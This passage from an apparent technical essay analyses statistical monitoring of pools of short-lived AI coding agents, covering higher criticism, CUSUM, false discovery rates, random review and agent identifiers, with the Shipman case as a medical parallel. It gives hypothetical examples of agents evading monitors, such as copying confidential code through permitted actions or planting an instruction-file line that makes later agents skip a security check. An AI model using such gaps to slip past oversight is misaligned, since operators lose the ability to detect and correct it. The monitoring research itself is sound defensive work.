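The maximum is much better when few instances are bad, and the sum is better when a few hundred or more are bad. An operator who doesn't know which case to expect can chart both.

Normal scores describe small counts poorly. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) finds that the theory carries over to counts when their means are larger than the logarithm of the number of units. For 10,000 instances that logarithm is 9.2, but the example pool's mean is 0.2. Each instance would need to make more than 900 calls to meet the condition. *Locally sharp goodness-of-fit testing in sup norm for high-dimensional counts* (2024) obtains the same limit when the means are large enough, even if only a handful of units are affected. For short-lived instances, exact binomial probabilities like those in the threshold table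 are more reliable.

### Higher criticism

Detection is harder in the intermediate case, where several dozen instances are each slightly unusual. They are too few to change the sum noticeably and too ordinary to produce a striking maximum. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed a statistic for this case from an idea of the statistician John Tukey.

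Tukey told his students about a young psychologist who ran 250 significance tests and was proud that 11 came out significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results was itself surprising, and called this *higher criticism*. Donoho and Jin extended the comparison from one significance level to many.

To apply it to a pool, the operator first gives each instance a p-value, the probability that an ordinary instance would look at least as unusual. For each level α, the operator then compares the fraction of instances with p-values at or below α with the fraction expected by chance, which is α itself. The statistic is the largest standardised excess:

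HC = max over α of √n(fraction significant at α − α)/√(α(1 − α)).

Each level α corresponds to a threshold count, so higher criticism amounts to trying many thresholds and keeping the most surprising one. The operator doesn't need to know in advance how many instances are bad or how bad they are.

Donoho and Jin showed how close this comes to the best possible test. They let a fraction ε = n⁻ᵝ of the instances be bad, with β between 1/2 and 1, and wrote the shift as μ = √(2r ln n). In a pool of 10,000, β = 1/2 means 100 bad instances and β = 3/4 means ten. As n grows, reliable detection is possible if r is above a *detection boundary* and impossible by any method if r is below it. The boundary is

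ρ(β) = β − 1/2 for β up to 3/4, and (1 − √(1 − β))² for larger β.

Ingster derived this boundary first and Jin found it independently, according to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021). Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above it. The maximum succeeds only above (1 − √(1 − β))², which equals the boundary when β is at least 3/4 and is higher when β is smaller. In the example pool, higher criticism therefore has a theoretical advantage when between ten and 100 instances are bad, but no advantage when only one is bad.

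One of Donoho and Jin's simulations shows where the advantage comes from. It shifted 1,000 of a million scores by about 2.04. Simple arithmetic shows that this moves the sum of the scores by only two standard deviations. About 23 ordinary scores and about 21 shifted ones should exceed 4.08, twice the shift. The shifted scores therefore raise the count above that threshold by more than four standard deviations. Thresholds well above the typical shifted score are informative because ordinary scores become rare there faster than shifted ones do.

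The boundary describes very large samples, and real pools can be far too small for it to be a reliable guide. Donoho and Jin calculated one case above the boundary, with β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, in which even ten billion observations gave an expected score of 2.29, below the level of about 2.5 that higher criticism typically reaches at that size when nothing is wrong. The basic theory also assumes that every bad instance is shifted by the same amount. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reviews work in which the bad cases also have a different variance from the ordinary ones, which changes the boundary considerably.

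Very small p-values can also inflate the statistic, so Donoho and Jin recommend ignoring those below 1/n. About once every three days, some ordinary instance in the example pool has five or more denials, and that one instance would push the unrestricted statistic above 8. The restricted statistic would use only thresholds of three denials or fewer, so an operator would need a separate rule for the single extreme instance.

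### Knowing that some instance is bad and knowing which

A test can give good evidence that a pool contains bad instances without identifying them. In the simulation with a million scores, about 43 or 44 would exceed the threshold of 4.08, and roughly half of those would be ordinary. About 979 of the 1,000 bad scores would fall below the threshold, mixed in with a much larger number of ordinary ones.

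Detection alone is still useful. An operator who knows that something is wrong can tighten permissions for every instance, stop starting new ones or read more transcripts. Shutting down or investigating a particular instance requires identifying it, which takes stronger evidence. Dandapanthula and Ramdas explain the difference by comparing two situations that differ only in whether one source of data has changed. Data from the other sources look the same in both situations, so they can't help to decide whether that source has changed, but they can contribute to a general alarm.

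When an operator flags individual instances, it matters how many of the flags are wrong. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flags that fall on ordinary instances. Benjamini and Hochberg devised the standard way to control it. The operator sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/n, and flags the first k instances. If the p-values are independent, the false discovery rate is then at most α.

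With α = 10% in the example pool, the rule always flags an instance with five or more denials. It flags those with four only if at least five instances have four or more, because strong evidence in several instances lowers the threshold for the others. If 100 instances in an hour had a 10% denial rate, the rule would flag about 14 instances, of which about 3% would be ordinary. If only one instance had that rate, the rule would flag it about 4% of the time. Controlling the false discovery rate makes the list of flagged instances more trustworthy, but 20 calls still provide too little evidence to reliably detect a single such instance. As a test for whether anything is wrong, the method has the same detection boundary as the maximum.

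### Following many streams over time

The methods so far analyse each hour separately. *Multi-stream change detection* follows many sequences of observations, called streams, over time and looks for a lasting change in some of them. A stream might come from one instance or from something that lasts longer, such as a server.

Mei proposed in 2010 running a separate CUSUM on every stream and raising an alarm when the sum of the CUSUMs crosses a threshold. Each CUSUM returns to zero when its stream looks normal, so ordinary streams can't cancel out the evidence from a bad one, as they can when the operator adds up the raw data. They do still add noise. Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, reduced this noise with a method that starts from a guess p₀ at the fraction of streams that will change. If ℓ is the log-likelihood ratio for a stream, a measure of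 how much better a change explains its data than no change, that stream contributes

log(1 − p₀ + p₀eˡ),

where the exponent l stands for ℓ. The contribution is close to zero when the evidence is weak and close to ℓ + log p₀ when it is strong, so a stream counts substantially only once it looks suspicious.

Xie and Siegmund compared the methods on 100 simulated streams, with a false alarm about every 5,000 observations. The mean of each affected stream rose by one standard deviation. The table gives the average number of observations per stream before an alarm.

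| Streams that changed | Maximum | Xie and Siegmund's method, p₀ = 0.1 | Mei's sum of CUSUMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 31.6 | 53.2 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 23.0 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The maximum performs best only when a single stream changes. Xie and Siegmund's method performs slightly worse in that case and much better in the others, so it is a sensible choice for an operator who doesn't know how far a problem has spread. However, *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (2016) argues that the method's computing and memory requirements make it impractical for large numbers of streams over long periods. Mei's method needs to store only one running value per stream.

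Even the fastest method in the first row needed more than 25 observations, but each instance in the example pool makes only 20 calls. These methods are therefore better suited to servers and other long-lived sources than to single instances.

Watching every stream closely may also cost too much, for example if the monitor is a language model that reads transcripts. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews rules for choosing which streams to watch. Under one of them, the monitor follows a single stream until its CUSUM raises an alarm or falls back to zero, then moves to the next. The monitor therefore spends little time on streams that look normal and more on those that don't. This rule works only if the suspicious stream lasts long enough for the monitor to reach a decision.

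When checked repeatedly, a control chart with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm. If an operator stops to investigate at that moment, every flagged instance is a false positive. Dandapanthula and Ramdas conclude that no such method can keep the worst-case false discovery rate below 100%, however rare its alarms are. They propose limiting the error in proportion to the expected length of monitoring instead.

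In their simulations of 100 streams with 400 observations each, correcting for the number of streams reduced false alarms but slowed detection. When nothing changed, separate charts without the correction raised at least one false alarm in 97% of runs, compared with 3% for the corrected method. When ten streams changed, the separate charts took 61 observations on average to identify eight of them, and the corrected method took 85.

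Most of this research assumes a fixed set of streams, but instances constantly enter and leave the pool. The method in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) allows streams to join and leave. It guarantees a limit on the false discovery rate at each fixed time, provided the number of simultaneous streams has a maximum. With a maximum of 1,000 running instances and a 10% false discovery rate, the method flags a lone instance only when its evidence score reaches 10,000.

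For a suspected denial rate of 10% against a normal rate of 1%, each denied call multiplies an instance's evidence score by 10 and each allowed call multiplies it by about 0.91. Four denials in 20 calls give a score of roughly 2,200, and five give roughly 24,000. The threshold is therefore about the same as with the simple count, at five denials. The advantage of this method is a guarantee that holds even when instances are not independent, as long as the operator has correctly modelled how each one normally behaves.

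### Random review

All these statistics rank instances by a metric. An operator can also read transcripts at random, which may reveal misbehaviour that no one thought to measure. If the operator reviews a share s of all instances, each bad run escapes with probability 1 − s. The probability of selecting at least one of m bad runs is therefore

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ.

If a pool contains one bad run, a random 1% sample has a 1% chance of including it. If the pool contains 100 bad runs, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one, and that chance reaches 95% at about 300 bad runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a formula of the same form to forecast the chance that at least one of n future queries will carry a risk of harmful output above a chosen level.

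In the example pool, a 1% sample is 100 transcripts an hour. At five minutes each, reviewers would need more than eight hours to read the sample from each hour of operation. If one instance an hour misbehaves, the operator will probably need several days to find a case, and about 12 days for a 95% chance. Random review is therefore a reasonable way to discover a recurring tendency, but it is likely to miss a single serious act. The formula also holds only if reviewers recognise misbehaviour whenever they read it. If they notice only half of the bad runs they read, a 95% chance of finding one requires about 600 bad runs instead of 300.

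Often the review finds nothing. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a rule for this situation, known as the *rule of three*, which they credit to Hanley. If an event has not occurred in N cases, and N is greater than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability p is about 3/N. The rule follows from setting the chance of N clean results, (1 − p)ᴺ, equal to 5%, which gives p ≈ 3/N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

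After a week of reading 100 transcripts an hour without a finding, the operator has 16,800 clean results and an upper limit of about 0.018% on the rate of bad runs. The pool ran 1.68 million instances that week, so up to about 300 of them could still have been bad. In general, a clean random sample covering a share s of all runs is compatible with up to about 3/s bad runs, whatever the size of the pool. To lower the limit to 30 bad runs, the operator would have to read 10% of all transcripts.

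The rule gives a cautious upper limit, not a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits. Suppose an operator reviews 300 transcripts from each of 20 equally common task types and finds no misbehaviour. Each type has an upper limit of 1%, so averaging the limits gives 1% for the pool, but applying the rule to all 6,000 transcripts together gives 0.05%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends using existing knowledge of the risk instead of a deliberately conservative bound, though there may be little such knowledge for a new model.

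### Acts that the metric does not record

Change-detection theory sets a limit on how quickly any method can work. If false alarms come no more often than once in γ observations on average, the delay before detection is at least about

(ln γ)/I,

as Halme and Koivunen explain. The quantity I, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence each observation provides, on average, that the metric's distribution has changed. The bound is exact only as false alarms become very rare, but it gives a useful rough guide.

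Suppose the example pool's operator accepts one false alarm a day, or one per 4.8 million calls. If the permission system denies every call an instance makes, I is 4.6 and the bound is between three and four calls. If it denies 10% of them, I is 0.14 and the bound is about 106 calls, more than five times as many as the instance makes in its lifetime.

If misbehaviour leaves the metric's distribution unchanged, I is zero and no amount of data on that metric will reveal it. For example, an instance might copy confidential code it is allowed to read into a change it is allowed to submit. Its denied calls have the same distribution as an ordinary instance's, so the total, the maximum and higher criticism all fail to detect it. The operator could find the copied code only in another record, such as the transcript or the submitted change.

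## What short lifetimes prevent a monitor from learning

An instance in the example pool makes 20 calls and then ends, so those calls are all the evidence a monitor will have about it. Whether 20 calls are enough depends on how far the instance departs from normal behaviour and how many false alarms the operator will accept.

### How many observations a monitor needs

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, derived the limit on detection speed given earlier, a delay of about (ln γ)/I observations when false alarms come once in γ observations on average. For calls with a normal denial rate p and a changed rate q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence I, or average evidence per call, is

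I = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose p is 1% and q is 5%. A denied call is five times as likely at the changed rate, so it adds ln 5, or 1.61, to the evidence for a change. An allowed call is slightly less likely at that rate, so it subtracts about 0.04. When the true rate is 5%, each call adds 0.0413 on average.

If the pool's operator accepts one false alarm per 100 hours, γ is 20 million calls and ln γ is 16.8. The monitor has to wait for about that much evidence, because smaller amounts turn up by chance too often. Dividing 16.8 by 0.0413 gives 407 calls. The table repeats the calculation for other denial rates.

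| Denial rate after the change | Average evidence per call | Calls needed | Equivalent in 20-call instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 0.00005 | 344,000 | 17,000 |
| 2% | 0.004 | 4,300 | 215 |
| 5% | 0.041 | 407 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 116 | 6 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 22 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 10 | 0.5 |

A monitor can detect a 50% denial rate within a single instance's lifetime but not a 5% rate, and the threshold is a little above 30%. The number of calls needed for detection rises steeply as the deviation gets smaller, a general property that *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) also notes.

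The CUSUM approaches this speed as false alarms become rarer, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries*, a review of Lorden's work. Lorden measured the delay in the worst case, when the change arrives at the least favourable moment. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) call that measure pessimistic, but the same formula holds for a milder one that averages over the data from before the change.

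These figures are asymptotic approximations and can be far off when false alarms are common. For example, a rule that raises an alarm at every denied call gives a false alarm once in 100 ordinary calls and catches a 5% denial rate after 20 calls on average, whereas the formula predicts 112. The error is smaller at one false alarm per 20 million calls, where the formula predicts 407 calls and a well-tuned CUSUM would take about 300, which is still 15 times the life of an instance.

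The operator could also start from the lifetime and ask how rare false alarms can be. *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* (Mei, 2006) studies this reversed problem, in which the detection delay is fixed in advance. For a 5% denial rate and an average delay of 20 calls, the operator would have to flag every denial. This rule would raise 2,000 false alarms an hour in the example pool and still miss the 36% of deviating instances that would have no denials.

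Real detectors often perform much worse than the theoretical limit, partly because nobody knows the exact distributions of the data before and after a change. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls the assumption of one known distribution for each "extremely oversimplified". Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured the gap for a monitor that reads a language model's output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and tries to catch the start of a false or unsupported passage. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The fastest detector caught only 24% of the passages, and took 11.5 tokens on average to catch those.

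Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's score, which captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the data. The rest arose because the sequences were too short for the asymptotic theory to apply. The false passages lasted about 11 tokens on average, so a typical alarm came around the time the passage ended. The figures come from a single dataset, and the 1.3-token minimum depends on a rough estimate of the divergence.

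### The missing baseline

The 407-call figure also assumes a known normal denial rate. The pool provides a good estimate for instances in general, but an instance with an unusual task may have a different normal rate. Its own earlier calls would then be a better baseline, and they would also help detect a change partway through its life, for example after it opened a web page with hostile instructions. A new instance has no earlier calls to use for either comparison.

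Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, used simulations to estimate how much data an ordinary chart of single measurements needs before its estimated limits can be trusted. With limits from 100 measurements, charts ran for an average of 574 observations before a false alarm, instead of the intended 370, but the standard deviation was 1,217. Many charts raised false alarms early, and a few ran for a very long time without one. Quesenberry recommended at least 300 measurements, which is the combined output of 15 instances at one measurement per call.

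*Self-starting charts* avoid a separate calibration period. Hawkins introduced a self-starting CUSUM in 1987 for measurements that follow a normal distribution, which might suit something like the length of an agent's responses. After n measurements with mean x̄ₙ and standard deviation sₙ, the chart compares the next one with them:

Tₙ₊₁ = (xₙ₊₁ − x̄ₙ)/sₙ.

If nothing has changed, √(n/(n + 1)) × Tₙ₊₁ follows Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a mean and standard deviation estimated from few data. The software converts this value into a standard normal score, adds it to a CUSUM, and then updates the mean and standard deviation with the new measurement. Quesenberry's Q charts, published in 1991, plot similar scores on a Shewhart chart from the third measurement onwards. Other versions handle binomial and Poisson counts.

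These charts can keep false alarms at the intended rate from the start, but they can't supply the missing information about what is normal. Bourazas (2024), in *A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts*, simulated Hawkins's method with a false-alarm run length of 370. The table gives the average number of observations before an alarm, as a range over three chart settings.

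| Normal observations before the shift | Shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 289–332 | 140–237 | 12–37 |
| 20 | 208–281 | 36–107 | 5–6 |
| 100 | 46–105 | 10–11 | 4–5 |

After only ten normal observations, the chart takes almost as long to detect a shift of half a standard deviation as it would to raise a false alarm. An instance that changes after its tenth call has ten calls left, so the chart has a reasonable chance of detecting only shifts of about two standard deviations or more. The chart also keeps updating its baseline after the shift, which gradually absorbs the new measurements. If an instance misbehaves from its first call, there is no shift to detect.

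Denied calls are especially difficult to monitor. After ten allowed calls, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so Hawkins's formula would divide by zero. The binomial Q chart avoids that problem, but ten calls still provide very little evidence about whether an instance's normal denial rate is 1% or 5%.

A better option is to take the baseline from earlier instances. Bourazas also tested a Bayesian chart, which can start with prior knowledge of the process. When a one-sigma shift came after ten normal observations, prior knowledge equivalent to four observations cut the average detection delay from 158 to 114. An operator usually has data from thousands of earlier instances with the same type of task.

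Factories that make many products in small batches do something similar. SAS's *Short Run Process Control* describes how they express each measurement as a distance from that product's target, in units of that product's standard deviation, so that measurements from all the products can go on one chart. For agents, the task type takes the place of the product. As with rational subgrouping, the categories must be narrow, or a legitimate but unusual task will look like misconduct.

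### Data that never reach the monitor

The calculations so far assume that the monitor receives every call an instance makes. In some metrics systems, including Prometheus, a collector polls each running program at fixed intervals to read its current counts. If the interval is 60 seconds, a 15-second instance has a one in four chance of being polled. If it isn't polled, the collector has no record that it existed. If it is, the poll comes halfway through its life on average, so the collector records only about an eighth of all the calls that 15-second instances make.

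Longer-lived instances lose a smaller share of their data. A six-minute instance gets six polls, the last an average of 30 seconds before it shuts down. The counts from those 30 seconds, about 8% of the instance's activity, are lost, and they may include the most important event. If the permission system immediately shuts down any instance that commits a serious violation, the violation always comes after the last poll and never appears in the polled data.

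An instance can send its final counts before it exits, but a crash or forced shutdown may prevent that. Counting denials in the permission system is more reliable, because that system handles every call and outlives the instances. It can log each denial immediately under the instance's identifier.

Looking only at running instances introduces a different error, called *length bias*. The chance that a snapshot includes an instance is proportional to how long the instance lives. Suppose three-quarters of the instances in the example pool live for two minutes and the rest for 18 minutes. The average lifetime is still six minutes, and about 1,000 instances are running at any moment. About 750 of them are long-lived, although only a quarter of all instances are.

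If short-lived instances are 75% of those started, they may still be only 25% of those running at any moment, because they end sooner. If 1% of the short-lived instances misbehave and none of the long-lived ones do, 0.75% of all instances misbehave, but the share in a snapshot is only 0.25%. The operator can avoid this bias by sampling from a list of all instances that started in a given hour. If only snapshots are available, the operator can weight each instance by one divided by its lifetime, once the lifetime is known.

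Early shutdowns also leave incomplete records. If the company ends every instance at its third denied call, no instance will reach the threshold of five denials discussed earlier. Ending instances at the first denial limits the damage further but leaves even less evidence. An instance with a 50% denial rate would last two calls on average, and its record would usually contain one denial, like those of about 1,800 ordinary instances an hour. The number of calls before the denial still provides some information, so the operator should compare denials per call instead of raw counts.

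### Combining successive instances

When one instance provides too little evidence, the operator can add up the evidence from several. A *grouping key* is an attribute that successive instances share, such as a credential or task type. The operator runs one CUSUM for each value of the key. When an instance ends, the running sum carries over to the next instance with the same key value.

An instance with a 5% denial rate has one denial in 20 calls on average. The denial adds 1.61 to the sum and the 19 allowed calls subtract 0.78, for a net gain of 0.83. The sum reaches 16.8 after about 20 such instances, which takes 24 minutes if one credential serves 50 instances an hour.

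The number of credentials doesn't affect the threshold. Each credential's chart raises a false alarm once in 20 million of its own calls, so all the charts together produce one per 20 million calls of the pool, or one per 100 hours. Keeping separate sets of charts for task type, credential, server and model version would produce four times as many false alarms. Raising the threshold by ln 4, or about 1.4, corrects for this and adds only about 34 calls to the delay in detecting a 5% denial rate. An operator who doesn't know where a problem will arise can therefore follow all four.

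Grouping works well only if most instances in the group share the deviation. If one instance in ten has a 5% denial rate and the rest are normal, the group's overall rate is 1.4%. Detecting that takes about 23,400 calls, or 1,170 instances, which is nearly a full day for a credential that serves 50 instances an hour. A badly chosen key therefore dilutes the deviation within the group, just as pooling all the instances does. For example, a fault in one server would be hard to find on a chart for a model version that runs on a hundred servers.

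The key also has to stay the same long enough for the sum to reach the threshold. If the company issues a new credential after every ten instances, the sum restarts from zero each time and gets only halfway. Changing the key is sometimes useful, though, because a new model version needs a new baseline.

Finally, the records must list each instance under the right group. The scheduler or permission system is a safer source for the grouping key than the instance's own description of its task, which may be wrong.

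### Identifiers for agents

Several researchers have proposed standard identifiers for AI agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) suggests giving one to each instance, such as a single chat session, and making information about the instance available to anyone who deals with it. The proposal is modelled on aircraft IDs, which identify a particular plane, such as one Boeing 747, and also let investigators look up information about other aircraft of the same type.

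*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. In the example pool, such an identifier would supply attribution and several grouping keys. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to operating system process IDs, which let an administrator restrict or stop one program without affecting others. It adds that an internet address may not reliably identify an instance.

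*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving each agent run its own ID, even if the run lasts only seconds. A copy of a running agent gets a new ID because its history diverges from the original's. This makes every action attributable to one run, but the IDs can't be used to group runs because no two runs share one. The framework also allows one ID to be derived from another. An ID derived from a lasting one, such as the user's, could both identify a run and link it to related runs.

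An identifier is useful only if others can't copy it. *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that proving where an instance came from may require cryptographic methods. Someone who stole a group's ID could add misbehaviour to that group's record, or use its good record to escape closer checks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal IDs, or use them to target particular agents and their users.

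*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one organisation's systems, from global ones that work anywhere on the internet. An operator could show outsiders only a global identifier and keep the link to its local records private.

### Disposable identities and privacy

Online communities have dealt with short-lived identities for decades. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed what happens when people can easily change their names online. Someone who has behaved badly can return as a newcomer, so other members have reason to distrust every newcomer. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have built up a good reputation.

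Friedman and Resnick modelled many players who meet at random, have finite lives, sometimes make mistakes and can change identities. They proved that no equilibrium in this model (a pattern of behaviour from which no player gains by departing) sustains significantly more cooperation than this arrangement of paying dues.

The scheduler assigns each instance a new identity automatically, but the effect on the monitor is much the same as if the instance had chosen it, since each record ends after 20 calls. The argument about incentives applies more directly to the people who start the instances. A customer who loses an account for misusing agents may be able to open another, so the operator has a reason to restrict new accounts at first.

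Dues make little sense for a single instance, which would be restricted for its whole lifetime, but they can work for a lasting key. In the example pool, instances under a new credential might start with limited permissions. About 120 ordinary calls, or six instances, are enough on average to favour a 1% denial rate over a 5% rate by 20 to 1. The company could then relax the restrictions, but it should keep the CUSUM running because a group that behaved well at first can change later.

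A lasting key creates a privacy problem because it links records that would otherwise stay separate. Twenty test repairs under one employee's credential together show when the employee works, on which projects and with what success, even though each repair may reveal little by itself. But a lasting key doesn't have to reveal who the person is. Ford and Strauss, two MIT researchers, argue that accountability online usually fails because people can discard their identities, not because they are anonymous. They propose *accountable pseudonyms*, which hide a person's real name but limit each person to one pseudonym.

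An operator could follow the same principle by replacing each credential's name with a permanent random code. The CUSUM also helps, because the operator can update its one stored number after each call and then delete the call's details. But if an alarm came after 20 instances, investigators would then have nothing to read and would have to wait for further instances to find out what was wrong. A reasonable compromise is to retain transcripts on a limited basis and allow access only after an alarm.

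### State that outlives an instance

When an instance ends, some of its work remains in files, saved notes, queued tasks, messages on a shared board or stored credentials. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* treats state and memory as part of an instance's identity, but in a pool where instances are replaced often, much of this state passes to later instances and can influence what they do.

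For example, an instance that is repairing a test might add a line to the project's instruction file telling agents to skip a slow security check, then shut down a minute later. Every later instance that reads the file skips the check, so the harmful behaviour persists even though no instance runs for more than a few minutes. Each of their records shows an agent following its written instructions.

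Lorden's formula treats observations as independent after the change, but 100 skipped checks with a single cause are not independent. A chart of skipped checks would correctly show that something had changed, but it would not show that 100 instances had each developed a tendency to avoid security checks.

Investigators can also examine lasting state after the instances have gone. If the operator records which instance wrote each version of a file and which instances read it, investigators can group instances by the version they read, compare those that read the altered version with similar ones that did not, and then trace the alteration to the instance that wrote it. Until the operator restores the file, every new instance will read the same instruction, even after the whole pool restarts.

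## Evidence from medicine and data centres

The pool of coding agents used so far is hypothetical, and the misbehaviour in it is assumed. Medicine and computing have real cases in which one harmful member of a large population went unnoticed while the population's totals looked normal. In both fields, investigators later worked out which records could have revealed the harmful member.

### One doctor among thousands

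Harold Shipman, a family doctor in the north of England, killed patients by injecting them with diamorphine, a strong opioid. Most of his victims were older women. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a public inquiry confirmed 215 murders and judged another 45 deaths to be probable murders. Shipman had practised for about 24 years when police arrested him in 1998, so the confirmed murders alone average roughly nine a year.

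England and Wales record more than 500,000 deaths a year. Even if that total varied only by chance, its standard deviation would be over 700, so nine extra deaths would move it by about 0.01 standard deviations. According to the Health Foundation, a British charity, the inquiry found that even the local bodies responsible for family doctors had no monitoring system that might have detected irregular conduct.

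The deaths were nevertheless visible in Shipman's individual figures. In 2001 Richard Baker, a professor reviewing Shipman's career for the government, counted the death certificates Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in his practice. He compared them with the number expected based on other local doctors' certificates. Among patients aged 65 and over, the excess was 175 women and 49 men, close to the number of older victims the inquiry later identified case by case.

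### Testing one doctor's record year by year

Baker's count covered Shipman's whole career. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) tested the record in time order to find out how early an alarm could have come. They used data on Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, and also applied the method to heart surgery, including operations at a Bristol hospital with a high death rate among children.

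The test is a relative of the CUSUM. It measures how much better the data fit a raised death rate than a normal one. Suppose that a doctor with normal mortality would have E deaths by a given date, and that O patients have actually died. For a doubled death rate, the evidence is

O ln 2 − E.

Each death adds 0.69 to the sum, and each death expected from the doctor's patient list subtracts 1. If a doctor has 20 deaths a year when ten are expected, the sum rises by about 3.9 a year. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care that used this kind of test, set the alarm at 4.6 for error rates of 1% and at 2.9 for error rates of 5%. As in a CUSUM, its sum could not fall below zero. The doctor above would cross 4.6 early in the second year.

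*Risk adjustment* fits E to the patients. A surgeon who accepts very ill patients will have more deaths than an equally good surgeon who does not. When a statistical model estimates each patient's probability p of dying, a test for doubled odds adds ln(2/(1 + p)) to the sum for a death and subtracts ln(1 + p) for a survival. A death adds 0.68 if the patient's risk was 1%, but only 0.43 if it was 30%. If the patient with a 30% risk survives, the sum falls by 0.26.

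Risk adjustment can change which units a chart flags without changing the number of flags much. *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates* covers ten years of coronary bypass operations at 27 New York hospitals. Charts of the raw death rates gave 14 alarms, and risk-adjusted charts gave 16. The study reports a sensitivity of 63%, which implies that only ten alarms appeared on both. The raw charts therefore missed six of the adjusted alarms and raised four that adjustment removed.

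Spiegelhalter and colleagues' method could have raised an alarm about Shipman at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest and a few weeks before his 65th victim died. Spiegelhalter and Best stress that this was possible only in theory, because nobody had mortality data for individual doctors at the time.

### A pilot with 1,009 doctors

A test that flags Shipman is of little use if it would also have flagged hundreds of innocent doctors. The inquiry therefore asked Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London to try a monitoring system on many doctors at once, and they published the results in *Following Shipman* (2003). Digital Health's *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work* (2003) reports that they linked the national death register for 1993 to 1999 with practices' patient lists. This gave annual deaths for 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities.

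Death rates differed more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjustment for age. The data contained little else about the patients' health, so the Imperial team widened the charts' limits to allow for overdispersion. They also adjusted the alarm thresholds for the number of doctors.

A CUSUM chart designed to detect a rise in mortality of two standard deviations flagged 33 doctors, including Shipman. The team estimated that this design would detect 97% of such rises, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A stricter design, for a rise of four standard deviations, flagged 12 doctors, again including Shipman, though his chart was not the most extreme.

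One correct flag in 12 is better than most of the detectors described earlier would achieve for such a rare offence. But England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors, and at the same proportions the strict design would flag about 320 of them and the looser one about 880. The strict chart would also have flagged Shipman much later than 1985. According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into events at an English hospital, the alarm would have come about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about him. The linked data began only in 1993, and the chart's wider limits probably added to the delay.

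*An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined five of the other 11 doctors, all of whom worked in West Sussex. Their patients' death rates, adjusted for age and sex, were 45% to 139% above the county average. About 37% of the deaths were in private hospitals and nursing homes, compared with 22% across the county. Doctors with higher patient mortality also had a larger share of deaths in these places, with a correlation of 0.95, although five doctors are very few for a correlation.

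Two experienced local doctors then read the notes of 153 patients whose death certificates the five had signed. They found no evidence of poor practice. In 114 cases at least one reviewer would also have signed the certificate. In the other 39 both were unsure, mainly because the notes lacked detail. Only one of those 39 records described the last illness adequately, compared with 92 of the 114.

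Billett and colleagues concluded that the five doctors' patients had high death rates because many were nursing-home residents. But they noted that nobody knew how many such residents each doctor had or how many deaths to expect among them, and that care in nursing homes can be poor. A doctor who harmed only nursing-home patients could look much like the five who did not. The reviewers also knew whom they were investigating and why, which may have influenced their judgement.

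### Funnel plots

While a CUSUM follows one doctor through time, a *funnel plot* compares many units over a single period. It plots each unit's rate against its size. The limits follow the proportion chart's formula, with the unit's size in place of the number of calls and a multiplier that sets the false-alarm rate. They narrow as unit size increases, which gives the plot its funnel shape. A simple ranking of rates doesn't correct for size, so it tends to put small units at both the top and the bottom.

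*Kunne statistikk avslørt morderen?* ("Could statistics have exposed the killer?"), a Norwegian article by Gulbrandsen, reports 99% limits that two English epidemiologists and a statistician calculated after the Shipman case, assuming that 1.1% of patients die each year. The table adds a third row, calculated the same way with a normal approximation.

| Patients on the list | Expected deaths in a year | Deaths that would justify an investigation | Extra deaths needed |
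|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | more than 21 | about 10 |
| 2,000 | 22 | more than 36 | about 15 |
| 10,000 | 110 | more than 137 | about 27 |

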